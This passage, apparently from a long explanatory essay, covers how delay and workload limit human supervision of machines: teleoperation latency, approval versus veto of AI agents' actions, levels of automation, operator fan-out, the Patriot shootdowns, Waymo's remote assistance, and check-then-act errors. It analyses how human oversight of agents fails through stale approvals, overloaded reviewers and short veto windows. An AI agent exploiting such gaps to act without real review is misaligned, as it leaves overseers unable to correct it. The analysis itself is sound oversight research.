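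The method fails when a change occurs that the model doesn't include. Suppose something knocks the arm 3 cm to one side. The estimate stays wrong by 3 cm for half a second, until the measurement arrives and the predictor corrects it. If the arm slips steadily at 2 cm per second, each correction is half a second old, and the estimate remains 1 cm off for as long as the slipping continues. A model that is wrong about the machine itself, such as a dry-road model used for a car on ice, also produces errors that reach the controller late. With a high gain, these errors can bring the oscillation back.

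Other people are harder still to predict. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, and a predictive display can account for this because the operator's commands largely determine where the car goes. A pedestrian may have walked 75 cm in that time, but the display still shows them in their old position, and someone who stepped into the road a quarter of a second ago doesn't appear at all. The display might even make the operator overconfident, because the car's position looks current while its surroundings are out of date.

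Some researchers have let operators work in a simulated copy of the remote site. A computer turns the operators' movements into commands that the real robot carries out later. The operators feel no delay, but the result depends on the copy matching the site when the robot acts.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that pauses for approval before each action also moves and waits, so the same formula for completion time applies. Zhu and colleagues measured a median gap of 1.4 minutes before a user's next message. At that rate, a task with 20 approvals would include about 28 minutes of waiting, which gives people a reason to prefer fewer, larger approvals. Black's students made a similar choice, using large moves where precision mattered little and many small ones for final positioning. An agent following this approach would group steps that are easy to undo and ask separately about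 the ones that are not. But a larger approval goes stale sooner, as with the 40 unused tables.

The other half of the strategy, waiting, works less well when a person has to approve an agent's actions. Black's blocks stayed where they were while the students waited, but a company's database keeps changing while the agent is paused, so approval is more like surgery on a moving target.

The stability condition becomes relevant when a person repeatedly adjusts something an agent is running, but it doesn't apply to a single yes or no, which has no gain. Suppose a manager sees in a ten-minute-old report that a website is overloaded and tells the agent to add 20 servers. The next report also predates the change and shows the same overload, so the manager asks for 20 more. Waiting for a report that reflects the first instruction would prevent this, for the same reason it helps with a robot arm.

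The thresholds in milliseconds don't apply to a reviewer. They describe how well people coordinate hand and eye, whereas a reviewer reads a request and makes a judgement. A delay affects that judgement only if it is long enough for the relevant facts to change.

Software can often preview what a command would do to the files or tables in the snapshot, much as a predictive display shows where a steering command will take a car. It has no similar model for predicting when a colleague will start using one of those tables, but it usually doesn't need one because it can check the table again when the agent acts.

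## Supervising machines that act by themselves between instructions

An operator can send a machine a goal and let it work out the movements on site, instead of guiding every movement through a delay. Engineers call this supervisory control. The machine reads its own sensors and corrects its errors, while the operator checks on it from time to time, gives it new instructions or takes over.

In the late 1970s, researchers at MIT were developing such a system for underwater robot arms. To have an arm unscrew a nut, the operator placed the gripper on the nut once and recorded the position. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the cycle. Otherwise the nut was free, and the arm returned control to the operator.

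An operator using the move-and-wait strategy would have to wait after every half turn. The arm checks the resistance itself, so it doesn't need to wait for a signal from the operator. The stability limit is also much less of a problem, because the correction loop now has only the arm's own delay.

The instruction can still become outdated. If a current moves the bolt after the operator records its position, the arm will reach for the wrong place.

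### From approval to veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, now known as levels of automation. Most later writers use a condensed version, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces and criticizes. A slightly simplified form of that version follows.

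| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person |
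| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A coding agent that asks before each command is at level 5. Turning on full automatic approval moves it to roughly level 7, since it then runs commands without waiting for approval. The user can still interrupt, but has no guaranteed time to do so.

At level 5 the agent doesn't act without an answer, so a slow reviewer delays the action. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time at level 6, the agent goes ahead and the reviewer loses the chance to decide. If the database agent had announced its deletions at 10:00 with a 15-minute veto window, it would have deleted the tables at 10:15, three minutes before the reviewer opened the request.

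The queue formula shows how often this could happen. If the reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour has 5 minutes to veto each action, the share of requests still unanswered when the window closes is e^(−(m − a)t), or 29% at 5 requests an hour, 66% at 15 and 92% at 19. This assumes that the reviewer takes requests in order, including those whose window has already closed. Skipping expired requests would leave more time for the rest, but the agent would still have carried out the expired ones without review. An overloaded reviewer therefore gives stale approvals at level 5, while at level 6 the agent carries out many actions before the reviewer has judged them.

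The description of level 6 has also changed. In the 1978 version that Johnson and colleagues quote, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version allows only "a restricted time to veto". A one-second window satisfies the condensed version but hardly the 1978 one. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original diagram for this level included no function for stopping the computer, although the description requires one.

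They also object that Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for a single decision, so a job with many decisions may not have one level. They doubt the order of the levels too, because a computer that chooses which options a person sees can have more influence than one that picks from a list the person already knows. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers a related complaint by saying that he and Verplank never intended the levels to guide designers. The levels are still a convenient way to describe who has to act for something to happen, but a designer needs other evidence to determine whether a person at level 6 can use the veto.

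### How many machines one person can supervise

A machine that works alone for a while leaves its operator free to supervise others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that one person can run at once:

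FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an inspection drone works by itself for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Its fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5, because four other drones can work while the operator deals with one. Doubling the neglect time to 16 minutes or halving the interaction time to 1 minute would raise the fan-out to 9.

The two times affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Similarly, an AI agent that works for an hour between approvals may produce an hour's worth of changes for the reviewer to read. Neglect time also depends on trust, since people step in sooner when they doubt the robot. Neglect time is hard to measure because a robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end.

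The formula assumes that two drones never need attention at once. If working periods and interactions vary at random, as review times do in the M/M/1 queue, an operator with five drones is busy about 80% of the time, and a drone that needs help waits an average of 2.5 minutes for it. About three of the five drones are working at any moment, instead of four.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, revised the formula to include waiting. They distinguished three sources of delay. The machine waits while the operator works out what to do, which is already part of IT. It also waits in a queue while the operator helps another machine, and it waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The last two make up the wait time, WT:

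FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 1 minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for another minute, the fan-out falls from 5 to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell offer this as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. Waits also grow with the number of machines, so waits measured with four drones may underestimate those in a team of eight.

Twelve people, most with military or piloting experience, took part in a test of the idea. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three worked with a text table of the schedule and three with a graphical timeline. Another three had a timeline on which the computer marked busy periods and recommended changes. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that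 required a new plan and one with 13.

Needs that the operators hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. In the harder session, adding the measured waits to the formula lowered the estimated number of drones per person by 36% to 67%.

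The 36% figure is for the group with the veto, so automatic firing did save its operators some time. The group that received recommendations struggled most, because its members spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Each group had only three people, so the differences between groups are weak evidence. The experiment measured waiting, so it doesn't show how reliably people vetoed a wrong shot.

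The same calculation applies to a person supervising AI agents. If each agent works for 8 minutes and then needs a 2-minute review, five agents take up all of the person's time, even under the optimistic formula. If the work and review times vary randomly around those averages, four agents keep the person busy 69% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance suffered significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

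### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Operators who fail to notice a need have lost some of their situation awareness, their understanding of what is going on around the system they supervise. Researchers usually divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A reviewer of the database request might see that a table has no recent users, realize that it feeds the year-end accounts and foresee that someone will need it in December. The snapshot on the screen helps the reviewer mainly with perceiving the facts.

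Automation can weaken all three. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that designers often automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice but must handle the most difficult situations. Taking over also requires recent knowledge of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators in industrial plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person with 30 seconds to veto an action has no such preparation unless they were already following events.

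Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer is given a job because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, a person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Human-factors researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) count both passive monitoring and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work. By this definition, the reviewer whom Baum and Laux place "in the loop" is out of it. The two uses are compatible because Baum and Laux mean that the process needs the person's consent, while Kaber and Endsley mean that the person is actively involved in the work.

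In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system (a program that applies an expert's rules), and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide without it, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

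A later study found that handing decisions to a computer isn't always harmful. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people carry out a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with occasional failures. People recovered less well from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But when the computer chose among the options, they had higher situation awareness and a lower workload, perhaps because not having to make each choice left them more attention for watching what happened.

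Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires, partly because users get into the habit of approving requests without much thought. Their evidence comes largely from studies of other automation and of AI use in general, which makes the argument plausible but leaves the size of the effect for agents uncertain. Unlike a drone operator, an agent's user can take half an hour to catch up before answering, provided the agent pauses safely.

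### How long people need to take over

Research on automated driving includes many measurements of how quickly people return to a task. The car drives until it reaches a situation it can't handle and then signals the driver to resume control. The time from this signal to the driver's first steering or braking action is the takeover time.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in a meta-analysis published in 2019. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

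At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. Because 2.7 seconds is an average, allowing only that long would leave many drivers too little time. Designers have to allow enough time for slower drivers, including those who were looking at a phone.

Vetoing an agent's action may well take longer than taking over a car. Drivers know what steering and braking do, and can start to brake before they fully understand the hazard. A reviewer deciding whether to stop a payment must first find out what the payment is for. Takeover times are therefore better treated as a rough minimum for noticing and responding to a signal than as an estimate of how long a judgement takes.

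### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite these cases as examples of people who had only seconds to overrule a machine, but the official findings differ slightly from that account.

In the first case, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft also failed to answer an automatic radio check used to identify friendly aircraft, most likely because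 its equipment had lost power. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A US investigation found that they had followed their procedures and believed they were firing in self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

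*Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a time of less than ten seconds between detecting the target and hitting it. The inquiry's figure of one minute is more credible because the inquiry had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements.

The second case, on 2 April, involved several groups of people, but this didn't help because they treated one another's errors as confirmation. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarizes US Central Command's findings, a Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake, and the command centre, now more confident, ordered the launch of two missiles.

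In both cases, people gave the order to fire, which is closer to approving an action than to vetoing one. The distinction may have mattered little to crews whose training encouraged them to accept the computer's classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said its operators were trained to trust the software.

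The board thought such a design would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, the Patriots engaged 9 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many flights, even a very small error rate per flight could produce a noticeable number of false alarms, and the crews shot down two friendly aircraft in those 30 days. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

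The operators would have needed to relearn some skills first. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports, from an Army briefing, that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had weakened. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of decline 20 years earlier.

### Whether a short veto window is supervision

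Some advocates want the law to guarantee human operators a minimum time to decide. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to respond very quickly would be exempt. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator becomes a rubber stamp. It acknowledges that training, experience and display design also matter, but says they can't help an operator who has no time.

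The driving studies support the claim that people need some minimum time to respond, since they rarely notice a signal and react to it in much under a second. The studies don't show that five seconds is enough for a difficult judgement. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired, because nothing they saw in that time contradicted the computer. A longer wait would probably have saved the aircraft, but only because the computer would have received new information about its flight path. Without that information, extra time to look at the screen might not have changed the crew's decision.

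Veto windows can be reasonable where approval would take too long. A crew under heavy missile attack may not be able to approve every shot, but a veto at least lets them stop one they recognize as wrong. Cummings and Mitchell's veto group lost less of its estimated capacity than the others, and Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that a person who doesn't have to make every choice can keep a better overview. An operator who is already watching closely and has information the machine lacks might use a short window well.

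A veto stops a wrong action only if the operator notices the warning, recognizes that the action is wrong and responds in time. If an operator notices 80% of the warnings, recognizes 70% of the wrong actions among those and responds in time to 90% of the ones they recognize, the veto stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, of wrong actions. If the same actions needed approval, each would wait until the operator answered, so only the 24% of wrong actions that the operator noticed and misjudged would go ahead. Correct actions would wait as well, which could be fatal in missile defence but would usually be a nuisance in a database clean-up.

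These percentages are invented, but an organization could measure its own by inserting harmless wrong actions into the stream and counting how many of them its supervisors stop. If they stop very few, the window creates a record that someone could have objected but provides little supervision. This test would be more informative than the length of the window, which is all a five-second rule can guarantee. ARI's proposed rule probably wouldn't have covered the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they were operating a defensive system against what they took to be an incoming missile.

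## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for advice

A driverless taxi or truck drives itself, and a person advises it only when it requests help. These remote assistants work in operations centres that can be thousands of kilometres away. Much of the public information about them comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

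At Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, an exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle or a vehicle that may be a school bus, and sends a question.
2. Waymo's software assigns the question to a free assistant with the right training for it.
3. The assistant looks at the car's camera views and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.

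The car remains in control of the driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. The agent in Wang, Liu and Wang's model similarly withdraws a question once it has found the answer. The car sometimes asks only as an extra check, when it could confidently proceed without help.

Waymo's remote assistants don't watch any particular car. They answer a question within seconds and return to a common pool, so they start each question without the knowledge of recent events that Bainbridge thought people need before taking over.

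At other companies, the assistants' work is closer to approving an AI agent's commands. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which an assistant approves or replaces. May Mobility's assistants can approve driving choices outside the range the company approved in advance. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* calls this kind of work "Decide & Approve". The work becomes incident response when the car has no specific question or plan and the assistant must work out what it should do.

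In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each question takes 20 seconds of an assistant's time, Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula implies that the staff can keep up only if each car goes at least 14 minutes between questions. That interval is plausible on a normal day, but not when many cars need help at once. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

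### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes over the network, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can impair the driving, as it did in the simulator experiments. A remote assistant leaves steering and braking to the car, so the car can avoid a pedestrian without waiting for a signal.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. They may do so only as a last resort, after the car has practically stopped, and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

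### How long an answer takes

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how long a person takes to start handling a car's request, and how long the car then takes to carry out an instruction. Most companies that gave figures reported only how long data takes to travel. The table lists these figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also draws on later correspondence with the companies.

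| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 ms |

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that they weren't comparable between companies and could mislead.

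Markey's office considers the longer delays a safety risk and objects in particular to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. It cites the 2019 driving study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

The human part of the delay is much longer than the transmission time. Waymo told Markey that the average time from question to answer, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". If that average is 5 seconds, transmission to and from a US centre takes 0.3 seconds, or 6% of it, and using a centre abroad adds another 0.2 seconds. A car moving at 35 mph covers about 4 metres in 0.25 seconds and 78 metres in 5 seconds. The distance between overseas staff and the car therefore adds little to the age of the information.

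An average also does not show how long the longest waits are. Waymo gave no worst-case time from question to answer, and none of the other companies gave any figure for how long their staff take to respond.

### Protection against outdated advice

The companies protect against outdated advice mainly by having the car check it again. Waymo says in its letter that the car keeps evaluating a suggestion while it drives, and that Waymo designed it to respond appropriately if its surroundings have changed. In a video that Waymo cites, an assistant suggests a path around an obstruction, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes merging again, and the car merges.

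May Mobility's cars must also validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox maintains in its letter that even if an assistant's pictures or sound are out of date, the car would not act on advice that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. Motional's cars check their surroundings at the moment they carry out a manoeuvre, which is the use time in an approval loop.

May Mobility also prevents its cars from executing expired commands. The company's letter mentions this alongside unauthorized commands in a paragraph on cybersecurity, so the main purpose may be to stop an attacker from resending an old message. The letter doesn't give the time limit. An expiry time stops a car from acting on a very late answer, but a cyclist can still enter the car's path in the time an assistant needs to answer.

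If no answer arrives, the car makes a safe stop. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck that received no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Motional and Nuro describe similar responses to a lost connection.

These protections work best when the person and the car judge different things. A street closed by roadworks may stay closed all afternoon, so a person's answer about it is still useful a minute later. The car can see for itself whether a cyclist is in the way, which changes from second to second. Waymo makes a similar distinction when it tells Markey that the questions its cars ask aren't meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

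A car may ask a remote assistant about a school bus's signals because its software is unsure what they show. The signals can change within seconds, and the car may be just as unsure when it looks again. Its second check can then confirm that the path is free of obstacles, but not that the assistant was right about the signals.

The letters give no figures for how often cars reject advice, or how often they accept advice they should have rejected. Waymo says it tests this behaviour before every software release, but its letter doesn't include the results.

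### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, as Texas law required.

According to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026), a stopped driverless car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered.

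Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. The NTSB's account doesn't rule this out, because it omits how long the answer took and what the assistant saw. But the car asked its question after it had stopped for the bus, and the signals were still active when it left. Even an old picture should therefore have led the assistant to answer "Yes", unless it dated from before the signals came on. The assistant seems more likely to have misread the scene than to have been misled by an outdated picture. The traffic still passing the bus may have made it look inactive, but that is a guess.

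Markey's office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Its concern about licences relates to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but this assistant was in Michigan.

The car was right to stop, but the remote assistant's answer led it to move. The car's second check did not prevent this mistake. The path was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would have given the car no reason to reject the advice.

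A short calculation shows why a car shouldn't treat such an answer as final. Suppose its software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and assistants answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98)

or about 16%. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, it would fall to about 0.4%. Two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. The car could also simply wait for the bus to leave, which would cost it little time. The NTSB hasn't explained how Waymo's software weighs an assistant's answer against the car's own estimate, so the numbers only illustrate the problem.

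Wrong advice explains only some of the school-bus incidents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, attributes earlier ones to software. Cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

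The NTSB added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November, the regulator opened a review of whether the software correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed the correction, and that the regulator had not yet determined their causes.

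### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin incident, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm this before crossing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It also acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and that the backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion.

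SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a public hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars also delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

An average wait of seconds can grow to minutes when many cars ask for help at once. If 1,500 cars each ask one question at the same moment, and all 70 assistants on duty worldwide answer them at 20 seconds each, the last car waits roughly 7 minutes. Some cars would reach another dark traffic signal and ask again before then. The requests arrived together because a single event prompted much of a city's fleet to ask the same question.

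Stress could also have affected the assistants' answers. Axios reports that Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiment with Mitchell, has warned that a stressed remote operator or a communication delay could put lives at risk. No published account of the blackout shows whether assistants gave worse advice that day.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the mobile network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants could recommend, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's account supports an overloaded queue but doesn't rule out the other possibilities. Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. Answering questions in order of arrival can then waste time, because a car may get permission to move while the car in front of it is still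 waiting.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in stages. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also told the hearing that it had given its emergency-hotline staff more training and begun dealing with the most urgent problems first. But it would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per assistant or when it would have more capacity.

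Giving the cars more information reduces the number of questions they ask, which is probably the most effective remedy when thousands of those questions have the same answer. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out, but with a much larger fleet they became a cause of disruption. The change removes a human check, so the cars have to judge dark signals correctly without it.

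### When a stopped car is in the way

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Parking at the roadside usually qualifies. Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would keep going is not clearly safe.

The argument affects how regulators and the public classify these cars. Waymo describes its system as level 4 on a widely used scale of driving automation, meaning that the car can reach a safe state without human help within set areas and conditions. Smith thinks that if a car has to wait for an assistant in a lane open to traffic, it would arguably be more accurate to call it level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over.

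Stopped cars have also caused trouble outside the blackout. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo car blocked emergency crews until a deputy constable drove it away, according to DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. San Francisco officials told Waymo that clearing its cars was not the city's job, and the company agreed that it relied too much on emergency workers to move them.

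Tesla gives this problem as its reason for allowing remote driving at low speed, since staff can move a badly placed car without sending someone to it. The argument is reasonable for a car that has already stopped, but remote driving would not have helped much in San Francisco if the remote staff were already overloaded.

Markey's office also points out that a safe stop is a good fallback only if the car can get off the road without advice. If an obstruction has trapped the car and it needs advice to get out, it may have to stay where it is until someone answers.

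### Whether it is enough that the car decides

The companies argue that advice can't make a car unsafe, because the car evaluates it and remains responsible for the driving. Some evidence supports them. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, a figure that includes any harm from bad advice. Motional reports that remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near miss. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found in 2025 that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidance and that its staff advised the cars rather than drove them.

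That record is good evidence that remote assistance doesn't often lead to serious crashes. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, because most wrong answers would not cause a serious crash. For example, the Austin car broke the law next to a bus that was picking up children, but the incident would not appear in injury statistics.

Critics such as Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of AI-controlled machines, object to the idea that remote assistants have no part in the driving. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, written with Junko Yoshida, he argues that people who determine whether a light is red, or whether a car may pass a school bus, are performing part of the driving task and so have a role in safety. Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024, before the Austin case,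 after a remote assistant gave it a wrong instruction.

Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, also asks what happens when a car fails to request help, can't stay safe while it waits, or receives bad advice. The companies' argument is most convincing for dangers the car can detect itself, such as a cyclist who appears after the assistant has answered. It is less convincing when the car depends on the assistant to interpret what its sensors show. It also doesn't solve the problem of long waits, because a car can't evaluate advice that hasn't arrived.

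Markey's office has asked the regulator to investigate remote assistance, and Markey is drafting legislation. A limit on network delay would be easy to enforce, but it would probably have changed little in Austin or San Francisco. It would be more useful to know how long cars wait for answers, how often the answers are wrong, and how often cars follow wrong answers.

Even a low error rate could matter for Waymo, which was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If one ride in ten involved an assistant's answer, and one answer in a thousand was wrong in a way that the car couldn't detect, its cars would receive about 40 such answers a week. The true number could be far lower or higher, and the companies have not published the figures needed to estimate it.

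## Check-then-act errors in software and AI agents

A driverless car compares a remote assistant's advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, but many programs check a condition and then act without confirming that it still holds. If the condition has changed in the meantime, the result is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. Security researchers have described such errors since the 1970s. They know two reliable remedies, and a third that looked convincing until other researchers defeated it. All three have counterparts in the design of AI agents.

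### A file name that leads somewhere new

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the classic case. A Unix program sometimes runs with more rights than the person using it. Suppose such a program saves notes to a file that the user names. Because the program can write to any file on the computer, it first checks with the operating system whether the user may change the file with that name. If so, it opens the file with that name and writes the notes.

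The operating system looks up a file name again each time a program uses it. If the name starts pointing to the system's password file just after the program checks it, the program writes to the password file. The check and the write both work as intended, but on different files. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

A check-then-act error requires two conditions. Time must pass between the check and the action that relies on it, and during that time someone must be able to change what was checked. Both conditions held in the database example. The second is easy to overlook with files, because a file's path runs through several folders, and anyone who can alter one of those folders can change which file the path refers to.

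Software can search for the first condition by scanning a program's code. Bishop and Dilger's prototype flagged 24 possible intervals in the mail program sendmail, and their analysis revealed a previously unreported flaw. A person still has to judge the second condition, because it depends on who can change what on a particular computer.

### Two ways to remove the gap

One remedy is to hold a stable reference. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the file itself rather than its name. If the program checks the file and writes to it through the same descriptor, nobody can redirect the write to another file by changing the name. However, the file's contents can still change between the check and the write.

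The other remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single operation that nothing can interrupt, called an atomic operation. For the notes program, the operating system could check the user's rights while opening the file, and refuse if they were insufficient. For the database, the agent could send the instruction "delete this table unless a program has used it since 10:00". This works only if the database prevents anyone from starting to use the table while it carries out the instruction.

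A stable reference would not have prevented the loss of the billing data, because the agent deleted exactly the tables that the reviewer had approved. A fact about one of those tables had changed since the approval, and only a check made as part of the deletion would have caught that reliably.

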